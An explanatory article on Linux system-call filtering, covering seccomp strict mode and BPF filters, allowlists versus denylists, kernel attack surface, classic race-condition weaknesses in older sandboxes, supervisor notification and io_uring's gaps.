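# System-call filtering and process sandboxing as fine-grained allowlists

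## System calls and why programs are denied most of them

System-call filtering is a security method in which an operating system restricts a running program to a list of permitted operations. To read a file, contact another computer or start a second program, a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a *system call*. Linux offers several hundred of these calls, but most programs need only some of them, and a filter blocks the rest. Web browsers apply filters to the code that displays web pages, container platforms such as Docker apply them to the software they host, and some developers of AI agents apply them to the programs that the agents write and run. The main mechanism on Linux is seccomp-bpf, which runs a small filter program at every system call. OpenBSD has pledge, which lets a program declare the broad groups of operations it will keep using. Each is usually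 one part of a *sandbox*, the whole set of restrictions on a program.

### How a program sends a file

A small program that sends the file report.txt to a server runs as a *process*, which is a running program with its own memory and a record of the user it runs for. The processor executes a process's instructions in a restricted mode, where they can calculate and change the process's own memory but cannot reach the disk, the network card or the memory of other processes. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, runs without those limits, and all processes on the machine share it.

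To open the file, the program calls the C library's open function. This function is a thin wrapper of the kind that the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes. It copies the arguments into processor registers, makes the system call and then passes on any error code. One register holds the number 257, which stands for the call openat on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Another holds the memory address where the file's name begins. A special instruction then switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to a fixed point in the kernel. The kernel looks up 257 in a table and runs the function listed there, which finds the file, checks that the user may read it and returns a small number, such as 3.

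That 3 is a *file descriptor*, an index into a table of open files and connections that the kernel keeps for the process. Numbers 0, 1 and 2 normally stand for the program's standard input, output and error messages, so 3 is the first one free. The program now refers to the file only by its descriptor, and the kernel does not check the file's permissions again for each read. A process that already holds a descriptor can therefore go on using it even if it could no longer open the file by name. Descriptors can refer to more than files. LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 26, 2026* (2026) describes the pidfd, a descriptor that stands for another process.

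The whole job takes seven different calls.

| Call | Number | What the kernel does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat | 257 | opens report.txt for reading | descriptor 3 |
| read | 0 | copies bytes from descriptor 3 into the process's memory | count of bytes |
| socket | 41 | creates an endpoint for network traffic | descriptor 4 |
| connect | 42 | links descriptor 4 to the server's address | success or an error |
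| write | 1 | sends bytes from memory through descriptor 4 | count of bytes |
| close | 3 | releases a descriptor | success or an error |
| exit_group | 231 | ends the process | none |

A real run also makes other calls, such as those that load the C library into memory before the program's own code begins. Even so, the program needs a few dozen calls at most.

### Two reasons to refuse the rest

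Without a filter, any process can request any system call the kernel offers, whatever the program's job. *Confine*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, presents a system that writes filters for containers and distinguishes two dangers in this.

One is misuse of the program's own access. If the server sends back malformed data, a bug in the program may let an attacker's instructions run inside the process with all the user's rights. A common next step is to call execve, which replaces the running program with another one, such as a command shell. The file-sending program never calls execve once it has started, so a filter can refuse that call. Filtering helps less when the attacker needs the same calls as the program, as is largely the case here. An attacker can use openat, read, socket, connect and write to copy the user's private keys to another machine, and a filter that checks calls only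 by name cannot block that transfer without also blocking the intended one.

The other danger is that the kernel contains bugs nobody has found yet, and each system call runs some of the kernel's code. A process that triggers the right bug can take over the kernel and the rest of the machine. The *attack surface* is the kernel code that a confined program can still cause to run. Denying a system call removes the code it runs from the attack surface, except for any code that a permitted call can also run.

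In August 2026, developers fixed a bug in an obscure system call, or1k_atomic, which swaps two words in memory and exists only on OpenRISC, a little-used processor design. According to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux 7.3-rc1* (2026), the kernel did not check the addresses passed to the call, so any unprivileged process could read or change the kernel's own memory. The Linux manual dates the call to version 3.1, which came out in 2011. For a program that did not need or1k_atomic, a filter could refuse the call without affecting the program, and so protect against the bug before it was public.

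The two aims can lead to opposite decisions about the same call. Preventing file theft gives no reason to deny waitid, which tells a process whether another process it started has ended, but Ghavamnia and colleagues cite a bug in waitid that let attackers break out of a container and take over the host. The reverse holds for execve, which has been in Linux since version 1.0 and whose code is used constantly, but which is among the calls that attackers most often want for what it does when it works correctly. Whoever writes a filter has to consider both aims for each call.

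Ghavamnia and colleagues tested Confine on 150 public Docker images, the packages from which containers start. For more than half of the images, it could block at least 145 of the kernel's 326 system calls. The number of blocked calls ranged from 100 to 219 across all the images. Blocking them made 51 known kernel vulnerabilities unreachable, in addition to the 25 that Docker's standard filter already covered. Administrators could fix known vulnerabilities by updating the kernel, so the figure matters as a proxy for unknown ones. It is a fair proxy only if future bugs turn up in roughly the same parts of the kernel as past ones.

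There is reason to expect many more kernel bugs. In *Linux 7.0*, the announcement of that kernel version, Torvalds (2026) suspected that AI tools were behind a run of small fixes and expected them to keep finding corner cases for a while. Six months later, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that the maintainer of the networking code attributed a third to a half of the patches in his development queue to AI. Most of these were low-priority fixes and clean-ups, so they are weak evidence about serious holes. But attackers can run the same tools, and a filter can protect a system after a bug is discovered and before its fix is installed.

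### Allowlists, denylists and new calls

The policy can be put as a rule. Write s for a system call and a for its arguments. An *allowlist* consists of a set A of calls and, for each call s in A, a condition C_s on the arguments. It permits a request only if

s ∈ A and C_s(a) is true.

For many calls the condition is empty, so every argument passes. For the file-sending program, A would contain the seven calls in the table and those needed at start-up. The condition on socket could require the first argument to be the code for internet connections, which would block the other kinds of network traffic the kernel supports.

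A *denylist* names a set D of calls, again with conditions if needed, and refuses requests that match while permitting all others. Suppose there are no conditions and D contains every call in a given kernel that is not in A. The two lists then produce the same decisions on that kernel. If the next version adds a call n, it is in neither A nor D, so the allowlist refuses it and the denylist permits it, even though nobody has examined what n does.

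This has happened more than once. Flatpak, a system for running desktop applications in a sandbox on Linux, used a denylist. In October 2021 its developers fixed a flaw that Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-41133* (2021) rates 7.8 out of 10. Linux had added new calls for mounting, which means attaching storage to the file tree. The Linux manual lists six that were added in version 5.2. Flatpak's filter did not block the newer calls, so an application could use them to replace or hide the file that other services used to recognise it as sandboxed. Those services then treated it as an ordinary program. The short-term fix, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-41133 flatpak* (2021), was a longer denylist. This closed the hole but would not block calls that Linux added later.

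Nix, a tool that builds software packages in a sandbox, had the same problem. Its filter had to stop build programs from creating setuid files, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. The filter blocked chmod and related calls, which change a file's permissions, when their arguments included the setuid bit. Then the kernel added fchmodat2, which does the same thing under a new system call number. Lix, an offshoot of Nix, responded by turning the filter into an allowlist. Lix's *libstore/build* cites the risk from new calls, and adds that a programmer may be unable to put a call on a denylist while the C library on the build machine has no name for it.

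An out-of-date allowlist refuses harmless new calls along with dangerous ones. Lix's filter answers an unlisted call with the error that an older kernel would give for a call it lacks. According to Lix, the worst result is that a very recent program fails just as it would have on last year's system. Google's ChromeOS uses a similar arrangement, and Chromium's *Linux System Call Table* warns developers that the hand-maintained lists do not pick up new calls automatically, which can cause confusing errors that appear only inside the container. Still, a developer will notice a program that breaks and can report it, whereas a call that a denylist has missed causes no failure that would reveal the omission.

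An allowlist can be long. Lix's includes nearly every system call that existed when it was written, because the developers wanted to keep the filter's behaviour almost unchanged. It permits ptrace, with which one process can control another, and init_module, which loads new code into the kernel. The list guards against future calls that could set the setuid bit, as intended, but does very little to reduce the attack surface.

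### The growth of the interface

Linux keeps gaining system calls. *Confine* counts 126 in the first version, from 1991, and 326 in the 2018 kernel that the study used. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, gives 349 for version 5.6, the newest in June 2020.

The number of system calls depends on the counting method. *Temporal System Call Specialization* lists 333 for Linux 4.15, while *Confine* lists 326 for a build of the same version. The available calls also differ between processor designs, and according to Chromium, a call can have a number even on a system that doesn't provide it.

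In Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, the system-call table for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors runs from 0 to 336 and from 424 to 472, excluding a separate block for a rarely used variant called x32. That makes 386 numbers, compared with 349 in version 5.6 counted the same way. The number of working calls is slightly lower because Linux has withdrawn a few. The newest entry is fchroot, which is number 472 in the patch reproduced in syzbot's *AI Trajectory*. The change log in Radix Linux's *syscall_64.tbl* lists nine additions between November 2024 and November 2025.

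The number of system calls is only a rough guide to the attack surface. `getpid` returns the process's ID and runs almost no kernel code, while `ioctl` passes commands to device drivers of every sort. The interface grows to support sandboxing as well as new hardware and faster programs. Linux 5.13 added three calls for Landlock, which lets a process restrict its own access to files.

### Accounts, namespaces and security modules

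The kernel had ways of restricting a process long before it had system-call filters, and they remain in force beside them.

The oldest is the *user account*. Each process runs under a user ID, and the kernel checks that ID against a file's owner and permissions before opening the file. The kernel also reserves certain operations, such as loading code into the kernel, for the administrator. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, which a process can hold separately. Lix can therefore leave init_module on its list, because the kernel refuses the call if the process lacks the right capability. Accounts separate users from one another but do little to separate one user's programs. A document viewer can normally read every file that its user can. It can also make nearly all system calls, including calls the kernel will refuse, and the kernel code that runs before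 the refusal is part of the attack surface.

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share, and those processes see only that version. Linux has namespaces for mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices, host names and user numbers, among others. In a network namespace with no link to the outside, the file-sending program could still call connect, but it would have no route to the server. A container is essentially a group of processes with its own namespaces and with limits on its use of memory and processor time. Unlike virtual machines, all containers on a host share one kernel, so a bug in that kernel can defeat the namespaces of every container.

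The third kind of restriction is the *Linux Security Module*, or LSM. The kernel contains hooks at the points where it is about to act on an object such as a file or a process, and a module attached to a hook can refuse the action. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock work this way. The check applies whichever system call led to the action, because the hook is at the point where the kernel acts on the object. It cannot protect the code that runs before the hook, or calls such as or1k_atomic that pass no hook.

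The new fchroot call changes the directory that a process sees as the top of the file tree, as the older chroot does, but it takes a file descriptor instead of a name (Cervesato, 2026, *fchroot*). The patch that introduced it (Brauner, *fs*) requires the caller to hold a particular capability within its user namespace and to have permission to enter the directory. The call then goes through the same security-module hook as chroot, so a module that already restricted chroot covers fchroot without any change. However, a system-call denylist written before October 2026 that names only chroot does not block fchroot.

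## How a Linux seccomp filter decides on a system call

Linux's first system-call filter, *seccomp* (short for secure computing), entered the kernel in 2005. Andrea Arcangeli designed it for a market in which people would rent out idle processors to run strangers' code. According to *A seccomp overview* (Edge, 2015), a process that switched it on could afterwards make only a fixed set of four calls: read, write, exit and sigreturn, which programs use after handling an interruption from the kernel. The kernel killed the process if it tried any other call. The market never took off, but Linux still offers this *strict mode*.

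Few programs can work under strict mode. The file-sending program could open report.txt and connect to the server first, then enter strict mode and copy data from one descriptor to the other. But the kernel would kill it when it called close. Even without that call, the kernel would kill it when it tried to exit, because C programs normally finish with exit_group, and strict mode permits the older exit but not exit_group, according to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*.

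Kelly and Fuh (2025), in *Sandboxing*, got zlib, a widely used compression library, to run in strict mode. Compression is close to ideal for this mode because the library only turns one stream of bytes into another. Even so, they had to build zlib into the program in advance, because loading it at run time takes system calls that strict mode forbids. They also had to replace the standard memory allocator, which makes forbidden calls too.

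### Programmable filters

Linux 3.5, released on 21 July 2012 (Cook, 2014, *seccomp update*), let each program supply its own filter. The filters use the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which originated in 1992 with the network monitor tcpdump. Copying every network packet out of the kernel for inspection was slow, so tcpdump gave the kernel a short test to run on each packet. With seccomp-bpf, the kernel runs the same kind of test on each system call.

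Filters are written in a very small language that can load a value from a read-only record, do arithmetic on it, compare it, jump forwards and return a result. A filter cannot jump backwards, so it cannot loop and always finishes. The kernel checks these properties when a process installs the filter and rejects any filter longer than 4,096 instructions.

A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot permit a call once and refuse it afterwards. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, explain that the software that starts a container often installs the filter while it still has the privileges to do so, and then launches the container's program with execve. The filter therefore has to permit execve for as long as the container runs, even if the program inside never needs it.

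Still, a list can be short. Horn (2020) says in *Re*, a message to the kernel mailing list, that the allowlist for the OpenSSH process that handles network traffic contains about 26 system calls.

### One decision, step by step

When a process with a filter makes a system call, the kernel pauses before it runs the requested function and fills in a small record from the processor's registers. For the call that opens report.txt, the record looks like this:

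| Field | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| nr | system call number | 257 |
| arch | code for the processor design whose numbering applies | 64-bit Intel/AMD |
| instruction_pointer | address of the instruction that made the call | somewhere in the C library |
| args[0] to args[5] | contents of the six argument registers | args[1] is the memory address of the file's name |

The filter can read the address in args[1] but cannot follow it to the name, a limit that the next section takes up.

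The kernel then runs the filter over the record. The filter returns a 32-bit number whose upper half selects an action, while the lower half can carry extra data such as an error code. There are eight actions, here in order of precedence, without the prefix SECCOMP_RET_ that their full names share:

| Action | What the kernel does | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | ends the whole process | no |
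| KILL_THREAD | ends only the thread that made the call | no |
| TRAP | sends the thread a signal, which the program can catch and handle | no |
| ERRNO | returns the error code that the filter chose | no |
| USER_NOTIF | passes the request to a supervising process | the supervisor decides |
| TRACE | passes control to an attached tracer, such as a debugger | the tracer decides |
| LOG | records the call | yes |
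| ALLOW | nothing further | yes |

A thread is one of several strands of execution that share a process's memory. According to the Linux man-pages, ending only one thread will probably leave the process in an inconsistent state. USER_NOTIF makes the call fail if no supervisor is present, and TRACE does the same if no tracer is present. Since version 4.14, the kernel kills the process if a filter returns a value that matches no known action.

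In practice, allowlist filters mostly handle an unlisted call by killing the process or returning an error. An error lets the program recover, for instance by falling back on an older call, which is why Lix's filter returns one. It also lets an attacker who controls the process keep trying other calls. Killing the process stops the attacker, but it also crashes the program whenever it makes a legitimate call that was left off the list.

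### Why a filter needs the no-new-privileges bit

An ordinary user can install a filter, which endangers setuid programs. Suppose a setuid program owned by the administrator starts with the administrator's rights, then calls setuid to switch to the ordinary user's account before it touches that user's data. A malicious user could install a filter that returns ERRNO with code 0, which means success, for setuid calls, and then start the program. The kernel would skip the call but report that it had worked, so the program would process data prepared by the malicious user while still running as administrator.

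The kernel prevents this by accepting a filter only if the process holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrator's capability, in its user namespace or has set a marker called *no_new_privs*. Once a process has set the marker, execve no longer grants extra rights to the programs that it or its descendants start. A setuid program still runs, but only with the rights of the user who started it, so a tool such as sudo, which needs its setuid rights, stops working inside the sandbox. The marker is also useful without filters. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* points out that if everything a user runs has the marker, an attacker with that user's account cannot gain rights by attacking setuid programs directly.

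### Inheritance and stacking

Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and a process keeps its filters when execve replaces its program. Otherwise, a confined program could escape by starting an unconfined helper. Each thread has its own filters. When one thread installs a filter, threads that are already running stay unfiltered unless the installing thread sets a flag, added to Linux in 2014, that applies the filter to all threads in the process.

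No process can remove or change a filter once it is in place. It can add another, provided the existing filters permit the call that does so. The kernel then runs all of them on every system call, newest first, and applies the strictest result. The code for this, by Arcangeli and Drewry, in *linux/kernel/seccomp.c*, is short because stricter actions have lower numbers, so that the kernel only has to keep the lowest. Write f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) for the actions that n filters return for the record x. The decision is

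min(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)),

and a further filter can lower this minimum or leave it as it is, but cannot raise it. For plain allowlists A₁ and A₂, the process keeps only the calls in both, A₁ ∩ A₂. If two filters return the same action, the data from the newer one counts. A new filter can thus change the error code that a refused call returns, but it cannot turn the refusal into permission.

This makes it safe to let untrusted code add filters to itself. It also means that a program's first filter must permit every call that later stages will need. Jia and colleagues report that the web server nginx uses 52 different calls while starting up and 93 while serving pages, with 36 in common. A filter installed at the start must therefore permit all 109, more than twice as many as start-up requires. They built an experimental version of seccomp that uses extended BPF, a newer and more powerful form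 of the language that lets a filter store the current stage. This reduced the number of calls permitted during start-up by 34% to 55% across six server programs.

Kernel developers had resisted earlier proposals of this kind. *Constant-action bitmaps for seccomp()* (Corbet, 2020) reports a worry that extended BPF would itself add to the attack surface, especially since unprivileged processes can install seccomp filters.

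### A small allowlist

The following filter permits a program to write to its standard output and to do nothing else.

```
1  if arch is not 64-bit Intel/AMD:      kill the process
2  if nr is not 1 (write):               kill the process
3  if args[0] is 1 (standard output):    allow
4  otherwise:                            return the error EPERM
```

Suppose the program writes the word "done" to descriptor 1. The architecture matches, and the call number and first argument are both 1, so line 3 allows the call. If the program instead writes to descriptor 4, the connection to the server in the earlier example, the record passes lines 1 and 2 but fails the test in line 3. The write does not happen, and the program receives the error code EPERM ("operation not permitted") and continues. If it tries to open report.txt, the call number is 257 and line 2 ends the process. Line 2 would also end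 the process when it tried to exit normally, so a usable version would also allow exit_group, number 231.

In actual BPF, line 3 takes more than one comparison, because an argument register holds 64 bits and BPF loads 32 at a time. The filter has to check that the lower half is 1 and the upper half is 0. The kernel ignores the upper half when it carries out write, because descriptors are 32-bit numbers. The filter would needlessly refuse a call with stray bits there, which does little harm. But if a denylist refused write only when the register held exactly 1, an attacker could set a bit in the upper half, pass the filter and still write to standard output. The Linux man-pages cite this kind of bypass as a reason to prefer allowlists.

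### What happens without the architecture check

Line 1 is there because the same number can refer to different system calls. Processors of this type can also run older 32-bit programs, for which the kernel keeps a second table with different numbers. A 64-bit process can use that table too, by entering the kernel through an older instruction. Number 1 there is exit, so if the small filter lacked line 1, a process could use number 1 to end itself, which is harmless.

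That is a coincidence, and it will not hold as the list grows. If the filter's author also permits stat, which returns a file's size and dates, the filter will allow call number 4. That number means stat in the 64-bit table but write in the 32-bit table, so a process could make the 32-bit call and write to any open descriptor, and the condition in line 3 would never apply. Adding munmap, which releases memory, would be worse because its number, 11, means execve in the 32-bit table.

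Strict mode itself had this flaw. In January 2009, Evans warned in *Problems with syscall filtering technologies on Linux* that call filters on Linux could confuse the two tables. In a follow-up, *Linux kernel "seccomp" facility minor vulnerability*, Evans described the effect on strict mode's four calls. A 64-bit process could use 15, the number of its permitted sigreturn call, to make the 32-bit call chmod and change a file's permissions. A 32-bit process could use its number for write to make the 64-bit call stat and learn which files existed. Evans rated the problem minor, partly because almost nobody used seccomp at the time. NVD's *CVE-2009-0835 Detail* (2009) lists kernels up to 2.6.28.7 as affected.

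Checking the architecture does not distinguish the rarely used x32 variant from ordinary 64-bit calls, because both have the same architecture code. They differ only in an extra bit that x32 sets in the call number. The small allowlist is still safe, because a number with that bit set cannot equal 1, so line 2 ends the process. A denylist has to refuse each forbidden call under both numbers, or refuse all numbers with the extra bit.

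Few developers write these comparisons by hand. The Linux man-pages suggest libseccomp, a library that generates the BPF program, including the architecture check, from the names of system calls and conditions on their arguments.

### What filtering costs

A filter runs on every system call, so the time it adds depends on how often a program makes them. Most measurements use getppid, which returns the parent process's ID. This call does almost no work, so the filter's share of the time is at its largest. Edge reports a test by Michael Kerrisk, then the maintainer of the Linux manual pages, in which a six-instruction filter made a loop of these calls take 25% longer. In a comment on the article, Kerrisk (2015) added that the figure fell to about 15% when the kernel translated the filter into machine code before running it.

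Jia and colleagues tested a more realistic filter, which refused 245 calls and permitted the rest, on a 3.6 GHz desktop processor.

| Set-up | Processor cycles per getppid call |
|---|---|
| no filter | 244 |
| libseccomp, default output | 493 |
| libseccomp, binary-tree option | 329 |
| kernel's cache of permitted calls | 298 |

The default filter compares the call number with each entry on its list in turn and doubles the time. The binary-tree option sorts the numbers and halves the range at each comparison, so 245 entries need about eight comparisons. Handing each decision to a supervising process instead took about 15,000 cycles.

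The default filter's extra 249 cycles per call take roughly 70 nanoseconds. A program that makes 100,000 system calls a second would spend about 0.7% of its time on this filtering, and most programs make fewer calls.

The kernel's cache removes most of this overhead. For most calls, many filters check only the call number, so the result for a given number is always the same. When a process installs a filter, the kernel simulates it once for every call number and architecture. If the filter returns ALLOW without reading any argument, the kernel sets a bit for that call and from then on permits it without running the filter. The kernel does not cache refusals, because speed matters little when a call fails. In the small allowlist, a rule that always allowed exit_group would qualify for the cache, but the rule for write would not because its result depends on the descriptor.

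Zhu (2020) published measurements in *seccomp*, with the patches that introduced the cache. A simple call took 646 nanoseconds without a filter and 675 with the cache and one or two filters. When the kernel had to run the filters in full, the call took 732 nanoseconds with three filters and 752 with four, or about 20 for each additional filter. The unfiltered call took nearly ten times as long as in the test by Jia and colleagues, so percentage overheads from one machine are a poor guide to those on another.

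Filters that check many arguments gain nothing from this cache, and they can slow whole applications. Jia and colleagues tested a policy that permitted only the combinations of system call and arguments seen in an earlier run. Adding a second kind of cache, which stored recently approved arguments, raised the throughput of three web servers by 10% on average. Three other server programs showed no significant change. Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid a filter that checks mainly call numbers.

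### Why the kernel's documentation says filtering "isn't a sandbox"

*Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes system-call filtering as a tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce the attack surface, and states that filtering "isn't a sandbox". It recommends other protections, possibly including a Linux Security Module, for rules about what a program may do with data.

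The small allowlist limits the program to descriptor 1, but the filter has no information about what descriptor 1 refers to. Whoever started the program may have connected that descriptor to a terminal, a file or a remote server, and the filter makes the same decision in each case. Keeping data on the machine requires either controlling which descriptors the process holds or running it in a network namespace with no link to the outside.

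Even strict mode leaves such gaps, and Kelly and Fuh found several around their confined compression library. On many Linux systems, a process can read the clock without a system call because the kernel places the necessary code and data in the process's own memory. An attacker who controls the library could therefore make it misbehave only on a certain date. If the process crashes, the kernel may save a copy of its memory or pass it to another program. The filter does not check this, because the process made no system call. The library can also return false or malicious data through its permitted output, so the receiving program must treat that data as untrusted.

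A filter restricts only system calls made after it is installed. Kelly and Fuh wrote a malicious version of a small library whose code ran before the program's main function, and so before the program entered strict mode. The library opened a file at that point, kept the descriptor, and later used the permitted write call to copy data out of the sandbox.

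## What a system-call filter cannot see

When the file-sending program opens report.txt, the filter receives the memory address of the file's name but not the name. A number in another register specifies whether to open the file for reading or writing, so a filter can permit opening files for reading only. It cannot permit report.txt and refuse the user's private keys, because both requests reach it as call 257, read-only, with only the address of a name.

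Other calls divide in the same way:

| Call | What a filter can check | What stays in memory |
|---|---|---|
| openat | read and write flags | file name |
| openat2, a newer version | size of the structure that holds the flags | file name and flags |
| socket | type of network and connection | nothing |
| connect | descriptor number | server's address and port |
| execve | nothing useful | program's name, arguments and environment |

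On 32-bit systems the older call socketcall keeps even the arguments of socket in memory, a gap that undid one of Docker's filters.

Linux system-call filters are deliberately designed not to follow pointers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this makes *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* attacks, in which an attacker changes a value after it is checked but before it is used, impossible. Earlier sandboxes did follow pointers, and attackers could bypass them this way.

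### Sandboxes that read file names

In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed many downloaded files to separate helper programs, such as the PostScript viewer ghostscript. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a sandbox for these helpers. Janus ran as a separate process and used the Solaris debugging interface to stop a helper at each sensitive system call. It checked the call's arguments against a policy, then let the call proceed or made it fail. The policy could name files, as in `path allow read,write /tmp/*`. Janus refused any call that no rule allowed.

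A later version of Janus for Linux moved part of the work into a kernel module, which suspended the process while the Janus program decided whether to allow the call. Niels Provos's Systrace, published in 2003 and included in OpenBSD and NetBSD, had a very similar design.

The same year, Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* described what had gone wrong during several rewrites of Janus. One policy let a web server accept traffic on port 80 over TCP but not over UDP. Janus kept its own record of which descriptors were TCP sockets. A program could close descriptor 7, a TCP socket, and use dup2 to make 7 a copy of a UDP socket. Janus still had 7 recorded as TCP and approved the request for port 80. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The new version queried the kernel for a descriptor's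 type.

A process can also obtain a file without opening it, since another process can send it an open descriptor through a local socket. Garfinkel warned that a monitor that guards only the obvious calls will miss this. Refusing calls could also be dangerous. Several FreeBSD services did not check whether setuid had succeeded, so if a sandbox refused the call, they kept running with the privileges it was meant to remove.

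### One race, step by step

The hardest problem to fix was timing. Suppose a monitor like Janus lets a program read report.txt and no other file. The program has two threads, A and B, which share its memory.

| Step | Event | Name in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A calls openat, and the monitor suspends A | report.txt |
| 2 | The monitor reads the name and approves the call | report.txt |
| 3 | B writes another name at the same address | private.key |
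| 4 | The kernel resumes A's call and reads the name for itself | private.key |
| 5 | A receives a descriptor for the private key | private.key |

The attack works whenever

t_check < t_write < t_use,

where the three times are those of steps 2, 3 and 4. Suspending A does not help, because B keeps running. A second process that shares the memory can do the same job as B. Numbers in registers are safe from this attack because the kernel copies them as soon as the call begins.

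The gap between check and use is short, but attackers can exploit it reliably. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) describes attacks on three systems that checked calls this way, with the gaps measured on a 3.2 GHz processor. In the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, which ran entirely in the kernel, the gap was often between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, roughly 2 to 5 microseconds. Systrace had to consult a separate process, which widened the gap to more than 100,000 cycles. When the administration tool sudo used Systrace to log commands, the gap for execve exceeded 430,000 cycles, about 134 microseconds. Watson's attacks succeeded every time on all three systems, so a faster check would not have been a defence.

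A machine with one processor was also vulnerable, although B cannot run there at the same time as the monitor. The attacker places the file name across two pages of memory and arranges for the second page, which holds only the last byte, to be on disk. The monitor copies the first part and waits for the rest. During the wait, B replaces the first part. The monitor then approves the old name in its copy, and the kernel later reads the new one.

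The toolkit came with 23 wrappers (small policy modules) for Unix systems, and Watson found such holes in 16 of them. The safe ones included a wrapper that looked only at call numbers and one that refused all privileged operations based on the process's credentials. Neither depended on anything the process could rewrite. Seccomp's filters also avoid depending on such data, so their policies cannot refer to files.

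Watson also bypassed the network address check in Sysjail, a container-like tool built on Systrace, by replacing the address after the check. With sudo, the attack changed the command line that went into the log, so an administrator reading the log would have seen a harmless command.

### When the name stays the same but the file changes

Garfinkel's version of Janus closed the race shown in the table. Its kernel module copied each file name into kernel memory, and both the monitor and the kernel then used that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

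Another process can change which file a name refers to after the monitor has checked it, without changing the name itself. Suppose the policy allows access to everything in /tmp, and a process working in /tmp/foo/bar asks for ../../etc/shadow. Each ".." means one directory up, so the monitor resolves the name to /tmp/etc/shadow and approves the request. A second process then moves the directory bar up one level, to /tmp/bar. When the kernel resolves the same name from there, it reaches /etc/shadow, which holds the system's password data.

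Symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files, allow the same trick. Garfinkel recounts three attempts to deal with them by refusing some operations:

1. Refusing to create links to forbidden files left the links that already existed.
2. Refusing to create or rename any link left the option of renaming the directories that contained links.
3. Refusing to open a file through a link protected only the last part of a path, since any directory earlier in it could be a link too.

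Watson calls a race *syntactic* if the argument itself changes and *semantic* if its meaning changes. The distinction matters for every later proposal to let filters read memory, because a protected copy of the name prevents only syntactic races.

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum's Ostia (2004) moved both the decision and the operation out of the confined process. Its kernel part, only 200 lines of code, refused every call that would open a file or create a socket. A small library inside the program turned these calls into messages to a trusted process, the agent. If the policy allowed the request, the agent opened the file and sent back the descriptor, which the program could then use to read and write directly. The program could still change its own copy of the file name, but the agent no longer used that copy. The agent had to avoid checking a path and then opening it in a separate step,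 which would bring back the semantic race.

### How a supervisor opens a file through seccomp

Linux now offers much the same arrangement through seccomp's *user notification*, the USER_NOTIF action in the earlier table. The Linux kernel documentation describes the parts, which fit together as follows when the file-sending program opens report.txt:

1. The filter returns USER_NOTIF for openat, and the kernel suspends the calling thread.
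2. A supervising process, which holds a special descriptor for the filter, receives an identifier for the request, the process number and the same record that the filter had.
3. The supervisor uses the address in the record to copy the file's name from the program's memory into its own.
4. It checks the copy against its policy and, if the policy allows the file, opens it.
5. It asks the kernel to place the new descriptor in the program's table and to return its number as the result of openat.

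The program receives descriptor 3 as if it had opened the file itself. Thread B can rewrite the name after step 3, but the kernel never executes the program's own openat. Container managers use notifications for calls such as mount, which they may want to modify before performing. Sandlock, a sandbox for AI agents, has a supervisor of this kind.

The supervisor can also answer with a flag that tells the kernel to continue with the original call, so the supervisor does not have to reproduce what the call does. But this brings back the race in the table, because the kernel reads the name from the program's memory again, after thread B has had time to change it. Copying the name before the decision makes no difference, because the kernel does not use the copy. The supervisor therefore cannot use the flag to enforce a rule about file names. It can safely use the flag for calls that it would permit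 whatever the memory contained, or where another mechanism will check the operation when it happens.

A newer option has a similar problem. It restarts a call if a signal interrupts it before the supervisor has received the request. The program's signal handler runs before the restart and may change the memory, so the documentation requires a new decision each time.

Supervision also has practical drawbacks. Jia and colleagues point out that each supervised call is much slower, because the processor has to switch to the supervisor and back. They add that some container tools deliberately run without a permanent background process, which leaves no obvious place for a supervisor. The slowdown is tolerable if the program opens files occasionally and then reads and writes through the descriptors, but not if the supervisor has to handle every read.

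### Operations that never appear as system calls

*io_uring*, which Linux added in 2019 for fast input and output, hides operations as well as file names from the filter. A program first calls io_uring_setup, which creates a submission queue and a completion queue in memory that the program and the kernel share. To open a file, the program writes an entry into the submission queue with a code for the operation and the address of the name. It can also add entries for reading, connecting and sending. The program then makes a single call, io_uring_enter, with the number of waiting entries, and the kernel puts the results in the completion queue. In one mode, a kernel thread checks the submission queue for new entries, so the program can add work without making any call.

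A seccomp filter can see that a program is calling io_uring_enter and how many entries are waiting, but it can't read the entries because they are in memory. If a filter refuses openat and connect but permits the io_uring calls, the program can still open files and contact servers through the io_uring queue. Axboe (2026), io_uring's maintainer, acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* that seccomp assumes a call's number and arguments describe the operation, so tools such as Docker could do little except disable io_uring entirely. A filter disables io_uring by refusing io_uring_setup. Linux Security Module hooks still apply when a program opens a file through the queue.

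The other objection to io_uring is its record of bugs. Google runs a programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. In June 2023, Koczka reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that 60% of the past year's submissions had used io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for these, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. Every submission that defeated Google's experimental defences also relied on io_uring.

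Google had disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers. On Android, a seccomp filter blocked apps from using it, and Google planned to use SELinux to limit access to a few system processes. The company was still looking into disabling it by default in GKE Autopilot, its managed container service.

Researchers who are paid per exploit search where they expect to find something, and one success draws others to the same code. Attackers have the same incentive, so the 60% is good evidence of where an unfiltered kernel was easiest to break at the time, but it does not measure io_uring's share of the kernel's bugs.

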